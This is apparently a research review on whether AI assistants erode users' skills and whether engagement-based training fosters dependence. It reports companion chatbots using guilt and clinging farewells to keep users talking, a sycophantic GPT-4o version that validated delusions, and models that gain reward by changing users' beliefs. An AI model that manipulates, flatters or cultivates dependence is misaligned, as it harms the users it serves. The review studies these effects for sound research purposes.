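People may also lose skills they already have, which is different from failing to learn Trio. The best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen, and they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, in a *Lancet* journal) compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

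The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The drop of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the tool, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible for the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with more patients may look less carefully at each one. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025)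 that the heavier workload might explain the fall.

Another figure from the same study also suggests that lost skill is not the whole explanation. With the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, lower than their unaided rate before it was introduced. Randomised trials of such tools have found an average gain of about 8 percentage points. If only the doctors' unaided skill had declined, one would expect the rate with the tool to match or exceed the old rate. The shortfall could be chance, and doctors who had become careless might do worse with or without the tool. But a change in the patients or the workload would explain both figures.

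The decline was also uneven. It was largest at the clinics that started with the highest rates, and those rates might have fallen towards the average anyway. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, though the men's change was too small to distinguish from chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

Budzyń and colleagues' explanation is that doctors who are used to the tool become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of ability, and a doctor might recover quickly once the tool was permanently removed. The study justifies a randomised trial, which its researchers call for, but on its own it is weak evidence that experts forget their skills after three months.

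### When does an assistant help people learn?

Other experiments have found that people do better on their own after using AI, and one of them used an ordinary chatbot with no guardrails. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an analytical essay, with or without the chatbot. They then took tests alone. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st, and the gain was still there a week later. AI made little difference to the quality of their essays.

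This is close to the opposite of what Barcaui found, although students in both studies were learning facts and concepts with an ordinary chatbot. One difference is that Contractor and Reyes's students were supervised in person, while Barcaui's worked on their own for two weeks and the ChatGPT group stopped much sooner. If AI explains a topic more efficiently, people who keep studying should learn more, and people who use the time saved for other things may learn less. Neither experiment tested this directly.

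The effect of ready help also depends on the task. A student can learn what inflation is from a clear explanation, but solving fractions or finding bugs takes practice, and reading someone else's solution is a poor substitute. Contractor and Reyes measured the kind of knowledge that people can learn well from explanations.

*How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, from the 190 Research Blog, describes an experiment by Mira Fischer, Holger Rau and Rainer Michael Rilke with 334 university students. The students prepared for an economics test, with money at stake, from a textbook alone or with an AI tutor that answered from the course material. Some had the tutor from the start, and others got it only after ten minutes of studying alone. Unrestricted access improved learning, and the tutor didn't reduce the effort students put into reading. However, the study session lasted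 only 25 minutes, and students about to take a test with money at stake have a strong reason to use a tutor for learning.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, tend to be even more favourable. In 2025 Ruiqi Deng and colleagues combined 69 studies and found that ChatGPT improved students' academic performance on average. They also warned about the quality of the studies, including how researchers had tested students afterwards. If students can use ChatGPT for the final assignment, a better mark shows how well they work with it, not what they could do alone. The same year, Joshua Weidlich and colleagues argued more broadly that many of these experiments don't make clear what students did with ChatGPT, what the comparison group did instead, or whether the outcome measured was learning at all. Combining many such studies gives a more precise estimate without making clear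 what is being estimated, so the individual trials with proper unaided tests deserve more weight.

### What happens over months?

A 25-minute session can't show the effects of a year of homework with an assistant. The longest randomised trial so far is *One Click Away*, in which Oreopoulos and Low followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Randomly chosen students spent their daily remedial mathematics sessions on Khan Academy, an online learning site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo set to coach them rather than give answers. Over a school year, this raised their achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, which would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The researchers estimate a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a student who took an active part all year.

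A coaching tutor did no harm over a long period and brought a small benefit. But practising on Khan Academy without AI produced about the same gains, so the benefit may have come from the exercises. Bastani and colleagues' GPT Tutor had a similar result over a much shorter period.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school students, suggests one reason why tutors add so little. It compared a mathematics practice program with and without AI support. Students with AI got through fewer questions but answered them more accurately. Talking to a tutor takes time away from practice, so even a good tutor has to teach enough to make up for the lost practice.

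There is much less evidence on ordinary, unguarded use over months. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports research by Strömberg and colleagues on students in China. Six months after students first used AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and the average time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Results in the entrance exams for high school and university fell by 18 to 24%, though the full drop took about two years to appear. Around four in five long-term users showed signs of handing their homework over to AI.

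If these figures are right, short experiments greatly understate the problem. Better homework and worse exams are what one would expect if students were copying. But students outside an experiment usually decide for themselves when to start using AI. A student who is falling behind has more reason to start, and her marks might have kept falling without it. The effect is also far larger than anything in the Tennessee trial, which is another reason for caution, though that trial tested a tutor that wouldn't do the homework.

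Evidence from Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, is more mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. There was no such link among users who belonged to teams for elite contests that forbid AI, and for some of them stronger signs of AI use went with better results in contests without it. People who know they will have to perform alone may use AI to practise more effectively. Or the contests may select people who were already using it that way, which is the explanation the researchers lean towards.

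### Which kinds of help do harm?

The main studies differ in almost every way, including the delay before testing. In the table, "SD" means standard deviations, and a minus sign means people did worse alone after using AI.

| Study | Sample | Time with AI | Kind of help | Delay before unaided test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first fractions experiment | 305 adults | About 10 minutes | Full answers on request | None | −0.45 SD, probably inflated |
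| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | 585 adults | About 10 minutes | Full answers on request | None | −0.20 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 adults | About 10 minutes | Full answers on request | None | −0.42 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Nearly 1,000 students across all groups | Four sessions | Full answers on request | Same session | −17% in marks |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Same school | Four sessions | Hints, with teachers' input | Same session | About zero |
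| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Up to 35 minutes | Full code on request | None | −0.74 SD |
| Barcaui | 85 undergraduates | Two weeks | Unrestricted chatbot | About 45 days | −0.68 SD |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 doctors, 1,443 patients | Three months | Marks on a screen | Days without the tool | −6 points in detection, not randomised |
| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates | One supervised task | Unrestricted chatbot | None, and one week | +0.27 SD |
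| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 schools | Up to two years | Coaching without answers | Measured by term | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |

The evidence of harm is strongest when an assistant gives complete answers to problems that people need to practise. Experiments by separate teams found this harm with fractions, school mathematics and code. The largest effects come from the smallest samples, which often suggests that the true effect is smaller. Liu and colleagues' second experiment gives the most trustworthy estimate of the immediate drop in adults' unaided performance.

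Hints and coaching did no measurable harm in any of these trials, but they weren't much better than ordinary practice. Explanations of an unfamiliar topic can leave people knowing more, provided they keep studying. There is too little evidence to tell whether experts who use AI for work they have already mastered become less able to do it alone.

The same chatbot can give all of these kinds of help, so its effect depends heavily on what people ask for, which depends partly on how easy it is to ask. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help on demand, then alone again. When help was easier to get, people asked for it more often. Those who asked for it did worse once it was gone, but they may have asked because they found the puzzles hard, so this doesn't prove that the help was to blame. Still,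 the first result suggests that a student with an assistant one click away will use it for problems she might otherwise have worked out herself.

Liu and colleagues point out that children need to learn fractions before they can learn algebra. Fractions may matter less to an adult with a calculator, just as people with GPS don't need to navigate by the stars.

### Is the way developers train assistants to blame?

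Liu and colleagues describe current assistants as optimised for instant, complete answers, and contrast them with a good mentor, who sometimes holds back. Training on ratings plausibly encourages such answers, because a student who wants her worksheet finished will tend to prefer ten answers to ten hints, as Ruth did.

But none of these studies varied the reward signal. They compared people who had an assistant with people who didn't, or compared chatbots with different instructions. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the solutions, and a printed answer sheet might have had the same effect. A model trained only to be correct would also give the answer when someone types "answer?". GPT Base and GPT Tutor were both built on GPT-4, so the difference in their students' results came from the instructions and the teachers' input, not from retraining.

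Nobody has shown that rewarding an assistant for approval or engagement makes it more likely to give complete answers to people who are trying to learn. Nor has anyone shown that people who use an assistant trained this way end up less able to work alone than they would with one trained differently.

An experiment could test both. Researchers would train copies of one model on different rewards, such as users' ratings for one and teachers' judgements of good teaching for another. They would give the copies to randomly chosen students for a term and record how often each copy supplied a full solution. They would then test the students without help at the end of term and again some months later. A third group with no assistant would show whether either copy was better than a textbook.

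## Does training for engagement undermine users' competence?

The skill trials found harm when people got complete answers to problems they needed to practise. A company could make this harm more common without meaning to, by training its assistant to bring people back. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers reward engagement, either in training or when they choose which version to release.
2. People who depend on an assistant use it more than people who can manage without it.
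3. Rewarding engagement therefore favours answers that make people dependent.
4. Dependent people practise less, so they become less able to do the work alone.

This outcome could occur without anyone at the company wanting it, but the argument requires all four steps to hold. If each step were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be only 41%. The skill trials support the claim about lost practice fairly well, at least for complete answers, but the rest of the argument is less certain.

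### When would engagement favour teaching?

Suppose Ruth has ten algebra problems a week and asks her assistant about half of them, one per visit. Then

visits = problems attempted × share she asks about = 10 × 0.5 = 5

Suppose a company tests two versions of an assistant. One gives a user instant answers, so she practises less and needs help more often. The other teaches her, so she soon needs less help.

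| Version | Problems a week | Share she asks about | Visits a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Instant answers | 10 | 70% | 7 |
| Teaching, same homework | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Teaching, and she takes on more | 20 | 40% | 8 |

If her homework stays the same, a company that rewards visits will choose instant answers. In the last row, getting better at algebra leads her to join a maths club, where she tries more and harder problems. She now visits 8 times a week, so the same company should choose teaching.

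Whether training for engagement undermines competence depends on how competence affects users' demand for help. The risk is greater with school homework, because the teacher decides how much there is and a better student needs less help with it. A programmer often has more ideas than time, so if a new skill lets her start more projects, it could easily create more questions than it removes.

The comparison also depends on how long visits are counted. If instant answers bring Ruth back 7 times a week, and teaching keeps her at 3 visits a week for ten weeks before she reaches 8, teaching is 40 visits behind after those ten weeks. It then gains one visit a week and draws level in week 50, after the school year has ended. A one-week test like Nie and colleagues' would show only 3 visits against 7.

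### Why people may use a product more than they want to

Heavy use can mislead a company about what its users want, even if it has no effect on their skill. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl, although the guest would rather have it out of reach. If the guest had been eating salad, refilling the bowl would be the right decision.

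Their model applies this to a feed of posts or videos. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and only what the reflective side wants counts as a benefit. An item is worth v to her on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a chance q that she still wants more, and a separate chance p that the item tempts her into the next one whether she wants it or not. On average,

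items per session = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

benefit per session = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p × W / (1 − p)

The parts with q cover the items she wants, and the parts with p cover those she later regrets. Suppose v is 1.4, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so she wants five items on average.

| Chance that an item tempts her into another | Items per session | Benefit per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 1 |
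| 2/3 | 7 | 0 |
| 3/4 | She stops visiting | Would be −1 |

A company that saw only session lengths would keep making the feed more tempting until the user suddenly quit. It also couldn't tell a tempting feed from a good one. If the feed didn't tempt her at all but was interesting enough that she wanted seven items, her sessions would also last seven items, but her benefit would be 2.8 instead of 0.

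Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only temptation varies, the most engaging feed gives the user no net benefit. In another of their examples, the more tempting items are also more valuable, so engagement and benefit rise together for a while, but the most engaging feed still gives the user no net benefit. The company in their model only wants users to be happy, but it mistakenly treats use as proof of benefit.

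Unlike users of a feed, people using an assistant have to ask for each answer, although an offer to write the next paragraph too may tempt them to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues' model also leaves out any lasting effect of use on the user, so it would not capture a loss of skill. They contrast it on this point with economic models of addiction.

### Can it pay to change the user?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study systems whose actions change how people judge them. A person's judgement depends on her current state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. If the system's total reward is the sum of her judgements at each moment, the system can increase it by doing what she likes or by changing what she likes.

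In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want to if he came to believe them. The first one he sees converts him and gives the system a reward of −100, and each later one gives it +100. The total reward is zero after two steps and positive from the third. The system therefore gains by converting Bob only if its planning horizon, the number of steps that count towards the total, is longer than two steps.

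A more general proof covers a simple case in which the user can change only once and can't change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, then over a long enough horizon the strategy that earns the most reward always includes changing the user, because the reward lost in changing her is limited while the gain keeps adding up. A longer horizon also lets the assistant learn kinds of influence that take many steps.

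Skill could work the same way, because a student who can't complete the square will value a full solution more than a student who can. Suppose an assistant that gives hints gets 5 visits a week. One that gives full answers gets only 4 at first, because students finish sooner, but after ten weeks they have fallen behind and visit 7 times a week. By then the full-answer assistant has had 10 fewer visits in total, and it makes up the difference by week 15. A company that counts visits over one week would choose hints, but over a year it would choose the assistant that makes students dependent.

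A longer horizon can also protect users. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which gets clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less, so a system that counts later clicks will avoid it. They say this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. In Ruth's case, teaching earned more reward only over a horizon of about a year. The outcome also depends on whether harm to the user eventually makes her use the system less.

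Carroll and colleagues also compare eight rules for deciding which judgements should count, such as the user's at the start, at the end or at each moment. Every rule either rewards some harmful influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. A tutor cannot avoid influence altogether, because its purpose is to change what students can do.

These results describe the best strategy for earning reward, which real training may not find. Ordinary RLHF scores answers soon after the assistant gives them, so it has little way to reward a strategy whose benefits appear only in week 15. But a company that compares versions by how often users return over several months could select the one that makes people dependent, even though no reward in training covered such a long period.

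### Do developers reward engagement?

Some companies openly optimize their chatbots for engagement. Meta ranked answers from its AI characters by how engaging they were, and most new versions increased use. Chai, an app for chatting with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, was an earlier example. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on what Chai's users did after each reply. The chatbot's weights stayed the same, but it wrote four possible replies to every message, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

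A reward model that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention, the share of new users who were active on the thirtieth day, by 12.1%. Another, which predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a replacement, made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two predictions raised retention by 30.3%. These are relative increases, so the combination would raise a retention rate of 10% to about 13%.

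Irvine and colleagues' paper is unfinished in places, with "X%" where some results should be, but its retention tests compared large groups of new users. The tests are good evidence that a company can raise return visits by rewarding them. They also suggest that people came back more for replies they were satisfied with than for replies that prolonged the chat. The researchers didn't measure whether users were better off or more dependent.

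There is less public evidence about general assistants. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries's *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), reports that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, users in A/B tests of that month's GPT-4o update came back more often to a version labelled "HH", but the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* adds that the company overruled the team because of the A/B tests.

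The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, so their account is fairly good evidence that return visits influenced a launch. It doesn't show that OpenAI used return visits as a reward signal in training, or why people returned. The new version could have been more useful, more flattering or both.

### Does engaging behaviour make people dependent?

Companion apps are where one would most expect to find tricks that keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six such apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, hints at a secret or other tactics to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellbeing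 app run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies used such tactics.

The contrast with Flourish is consistent with the idea that commercial incentives matter, but Flourish is only one app. The test also can't show why the apps gave these replies. A company may have trained its model to give them, someone may have written a clingy character, or the model may have picked up the style from fiction. Chai had published a method for rewarding engagement two years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of the five.

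De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After the chatbot replied, they could leave or continue. In a separate experiment, another 1,137 people imagined getting one of these replies from an app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit |
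|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Curiosity, rather than enjoyment, helped explain why people stayed for "one more thing". Anger led people to send more messages without staying longer. In a sample of conversations that continued, about three quarters of people said again that they wanted to leave. This is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues mean by temptation, since people did more of something without valuing it more.

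A company that tested these replies would probably drop the ones that beg or grab the user's arm, because they make people want to quit. It would have less reason to drop the "one more thing" reply, which kept people longest and had no detectable effect on their intention to quit. But someone who stays for another minute and a half is far from dependent.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested for dependence over a longer period. They made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B by directly adjusting its internal activity, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults each to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

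In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points. Yet people with the warm versions felt an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and after the month they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. They didn't find the warm versions more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better. About 23% of all participants liked their assistant less over time while feeling sadder to part from it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the warm versions caused this pattern in about one extra person for every 23 who used them instead of the cold ones.

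A company that relied on ratings from a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm assistant after a month. If it instead measured how much people wanted to come back, it might still favour warmth after they had begun to like the warm assistant less. But engagement and attachment both peaked with the moderately warm version, and the warmest one put people off.

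The experiment leaves some doubt about how this would affect ordinary use. Participants talked to the assistant on a schedule, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, so the results don't show how often they would have opened it by choice. Also, their sadness at parting grew mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose access.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. One would expect this rise if companies were selecting for engagement, but deliberate choices about tone could also cause it.

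*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day by text, with a neutral voice, or with a more expressive, engaging voice. The engaging voice increased use to an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text.

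Participants who used the engaging voice were nevertheless slightly less emotionally dependent at the end than text users who spent the same amount of time talking to the chatbot. Because the voice itself changed how long people talked, matching them on time partly undoes the random assignment, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that engaging design creates dependence. Someone who talks for six minutes a day by text may have been keener on chatbots from the start than someone who talks for that long with an engaging voice.

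Across all versions, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent, and they socialised less. This fits the argument, but lonely or dependent people may have chosen to use it more. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* says that these correlations don't establish cause. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

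None of these studies tested whether people became less competent. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the preregistered questions for the OpenAI and MIT trial, which concern loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. A person can miss a chatbot and still solve equations without it, whereas Ruth can't complete the square alone but probably wouldn't feel sad to lose the program that did it for her. Research on companions therefore shows that an assistant's design can affect attachment, but gives only a hint of how engagement rewards would affect skill.

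### Do people learn more from apps that keep them engaged?

Learning apps allow a better comparison because researchers can measure both how much people use them and what they learn. In 2016, Burr Settles and Brendan Meeder built a model for the language app Duolingo that estimated when each learner would forget a word, so that the app could bring it up for practice before then. In a live test, daily engagement rose by 12%, so a change meant to help people remember also brought them back to the app. But the test didn't measure how many words people could remember without the app.

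Many learning apps also use points, badges, rankings and daily streaks, a practice called gamification. A streak rewards a learner for using the app each day, so two minutes on words she already knows will preserve it as well as an hour on difficult grammar. In 2022 Reza Hadi Mogavi and colleagues described Duolingo users who became so absorbed in the game that it distracted them from learning. Their study was qualitative, so it can't show how common this is.

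Gamification seems to help learning on average. A 2020 meta-analysis by Michael Sailer and Lisa Homner found a gain of 0.49 standard deviations on outcomes such as knowledge tests, and this gain held up in the more rigorous studies. The gains in motivation were smaller and less reliable. Rewards for engagement can therefore go together with learning when the engaging activity is practice, such as when a student does extra exercises to win a badge.

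The results vary, though. In a 2015 study, Michael Hanus and Jesse Fox followed 80 students for a semester in two versions of a university course, one of which had badges and a leaderboard. Students in that version became less motivated over time than those in the ordinary course, and their lower motivation was linked to lower exam scores. The researchers compared existing classes rather than assigning students at random, so other differences between the classes may have contributed.

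Rewards can also make people less interested in an activity they already like. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some nursery children a certificate for drawing. One to two weeks later, when no certificate was offered, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had been promised nothing. One explanation is that they now saw drawing as something they did for the certificate.

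Psychologists have argued about how general this effect is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce reviewed the experiments in 1994 and concluded that rewards usually do little harm to motivation. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments and found that expected prizes tended to reduce people's later interest in enjoyable tasks. Praise tended to increase that interest, though more clearly in university students than in children.

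If this applies to AI tutors, a student who practises to keep a streak going may stop when the streak ends, while honest praise for progress could help her continue. An assistant that does her homework poses a different problem, because it gives her a finished worksheet without the practice that a streak at least requires.

### Does lasting use show real value?

Developers can reply that people don't keep returning to a product that fails them. OpenAI makes a version of this argument, rejecting time spent as a goal but treating return visits as a sign of usefulness. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person's reflective side decides whether to visit at all, so a return visit is better evidence of what the person wants than a long session is. Chai's results are consistent with this, since rewarding satisfactory replies raised retention more than rewarding longer conversations did.

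The reply is a good answer to the charge that engagement rewards produce only tricks, but it works less well for competence, because people judge an assistant against what they could do without it. Suppose Ruth gets a value of 1.4 from each problem she does with the assistant and 1 from spending the same time working alone, so the assistant's net benefit to her is 0.4. After months of copying answers, she gets only 0.7 from working alone. The net benefit has risen to 0.7, so she has more reason to return, although the assistant is no better and she can do less without it.

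When a user's skill declines, her return visits still reflect real value, because the assistant now makes a bigger difference to her. But a company can't tell from those visits whether the assistant improved or her skill declined. The same problem affects surveys that ask people how much they would miss a product, because people who have forgotten how to manage without it will miss it most.

### The missing experiment

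No study has yet directly tested whether rewarding engagement causes users to lose skill. Chai's experiments measured retention, Kirk and colleagues measured attachment, and none of the trials that measured skill varied the reward.

Researchers could first test how competence affects students' use of an assistant, without retraining the model. They would randomly choose half of a group of students to receive a month of lessons from a human teacher on topics they often bring to the assistant. All the students would keep using the same assistant, and the researchers would count their visits for the rest of the year. If the taught students visited less than the others, a company that rewarded visits would have a reason to prefer answers that teach little, whereas if they visited more, it would have a reason to prefer answers that teach well. The researchers should also record how many problems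 each student attempts and what share of them the student asks the assistant about, since one could rise while the other falls. They could repeat the study with programmers, who can choose to take on more work.

A second trial would test the untested link between training for engagement and users' competence, with the same design as the proposed comparison of users' ratings and teachers' judgements. Researchers would train one copy of a model to increase return visits, using a predictor built from earlier students' records, much as Chai did. They would train another copy only on whether its answers are correct. Both copies would start with the same abilities and instructions and be trained for the same number of rounds. For a school year, two groups of students could each use one of the copies as much as they liked, and a third group would have no assistant.

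If the argument is right, students with the engagement-trained copy will visit more than those with the other copy, ask for complete solutions more often and do worse on the tests taken without AI. If they visit more but score just as well, engagement can rise without harming skill. If both groups with an assistant score equally far below the group without one, the likely cause is ready access to answers, and the choice of reward makes little difference.

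The trial would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly

students per group = 16 / d²

Detecting a gap of 0.2, like the one in Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment, would take about 400 students in each of three groups, or 1,200 in all. Researchers would need more if they assigned whole classes instead of individual students, because classmates share a teacher and tend to get similar results. They should also test students during the year and stop early if one group is clearly falling behind.

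## What changes to training, products and law would protect users' learning?

Ruth gave her copied worksheet a thumbs up on Tuesday and found out on Friday that she couldn't complete the square. A developer could reward the assistant for something other than her immediate rating, a product could offer her a hint before the answer, and a legislature could ban some ways of keeping her online. Researchers have tested several changes to training and products, though mostly over short periods or with simulated users. The new laws mainly cover emotional attachment and contain little about skill.

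### Ratings given after the consequences

In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a training method meant to stop bad advice from earning good ratings before anyone has acted on it. If a shopping assistant wrongly tells a customer that a television has the feature she wants, she will probably rate the advice highly until she gets the television home.

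Waiting for real outcomes would make training very slow, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate what happens after the user follows the advice. The rater sees this simulation before giving a score. They tried the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Models trained on hindsight ratings served users' goals better than models trained on immediate ratings, and a test with real people also favoured the hindsight-trained models.

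Lost skill is harder to simulate than a bad purchase. The television either has the feature or it doesn't, but a simulation of Ruth's week must accurately model how little she learns from copying. If the simulation counts reading ten correct solutions as learning the method, copying will look good even in hindsight. Feedback from real students after the fact can also be wrong, because a student who fails a test may blame the test instead of the copying.

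### Rewards for whole conversations

Ordinary RLHF usually scores one reply at a time, which favours a complete answer now over a question that would lead to a better answer later. CollabLLM, which Shirley Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores a reply by its effect on the rest of the conversation. During training, a simulated user continues the conversation several times from each candidate reply. The reward depends on whether the task succeeds, how much text the user has to deal with and how interactive the assistant is.

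Wu and colleagues reported that CollabLLM performed 18.5% better than their comparison models on writing, coding and mathematics tasks, and that language models rated it 46.3% better on interactivity. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%.

This is an improvement for someone who wants a document, but not necessarily for someone who wants to learn to write one. A reward that counts finished problems and subtracts for length would give Ruth's thirty messages about factorising on Monday a low score and Tuesday's two messages a very high one. Looking further ahead helps a learner only if the reward includes what she can do at the end.

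### How to reward a tutor for teaching

David Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues (2025) built a reward that comes closer to this. They trained a tutor with 7 billion weights on conversations with a simulated student, as follows:

1. The student, played by another language model, gets a mathematics problem that it often fails.
2. The tutor and student discuss the problem.
3. The student then tries the problem several times, and the share of correct attempts becomes the main part of the reward.
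4. Other language models read the conversation and check whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether it taught well. If they reject the conversation, the tutor loses a fixed penalty.
5. Training makes the kinds of replies that led to higher rewards more likely.

In symbols,

reward = share of attempts solved − λ × (1 if the judges reject the conversation, otherwise 0)

Suppose a student's success rate is 95% when the tutor states the answer and 60% when it gives hints. If the reward is the success rate alone, stating the answer gets the higher reward, 0.95 compared with 0.60. Subtracting a penalty of 0.5 for stating the answer lowers that reward to 0.45, so giving hints gets the higher reward. Any penalty above 0.35 has this effect.

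The trained tutors behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. With no penalty, the student's success rose most, but largely because the tutor gave answers away. With a higher penalty, the tutor gave away fewer answers, but the student's success also rose less. By the researchers' measures, the small tutor performed about as well as much larger models, including Google's LearnLM, a version of Gemini trained for teaching.

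The main weakness of this reward is that the simulated student attempts the same problem with the conversation still available, so a high score may show only that it can follow instructions it has just received. Unlike a real student, it also doesn't get bored and can't switch from the tutor to an ordinary chatbot. A better reward would test the student on a new problem without access to the conversation, ideally with a real student some days later.

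In 2025 Google and the learning company Eedi tested LearnLM with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. LearnLM drafted messages, and human tutors checked them before sending, approving 76.4% with few or no changes. Pupils who got this help solved 66.2% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. Problems on a new topic are a much better test of learning than the same problem again. But the trial was small and exploratory, so the gap could be due to chance, and the human supervision makes it uncertain how LearnLM would do by itself.

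### Can developers measure what users can do alone?

Rewarding an assistant for teaching requires a measure of how well users perform without it, which a chatbot company normally doesn't have. A test at the end of term is a poor reward signal for individual answers, because if a student gets 300 answers during the term and one mark at the end, nobody can tell which answers helped.

The same test works better for choosing between versions of an assistant. By the sample-size rule of 16 / d², detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes 6,400 students per version, which is few for a product with millions of users. Getting them to take the test is harder. If only one in twenty agreed, the company would have to invite 128,000 students per version, and those who agreed might be unusually keen. Some would also cheat, as people did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies. A trial through schools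 would give better data than a pop-up quiz because schools could supervise the test.

Linking chats to marks would also reduce children's privacy, because it would give a company a record of what each child asked, how she did afterwards and perhaps how quickly she gives up. Gluck and Fryc (2026), who tracked 98 chatbot bills in 34 American states for *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, note that bills with privacy limits often let companies collect only the data they need to provide what the user asked for. A strict limit of this kind could protect children from profiling, but it could also prevent a company from finding out whether its product harms their learning. Schools could get round this by keeping the marks and sending the company only the average for each version of the product.

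### Should an assistant teach someone who wants an answer?

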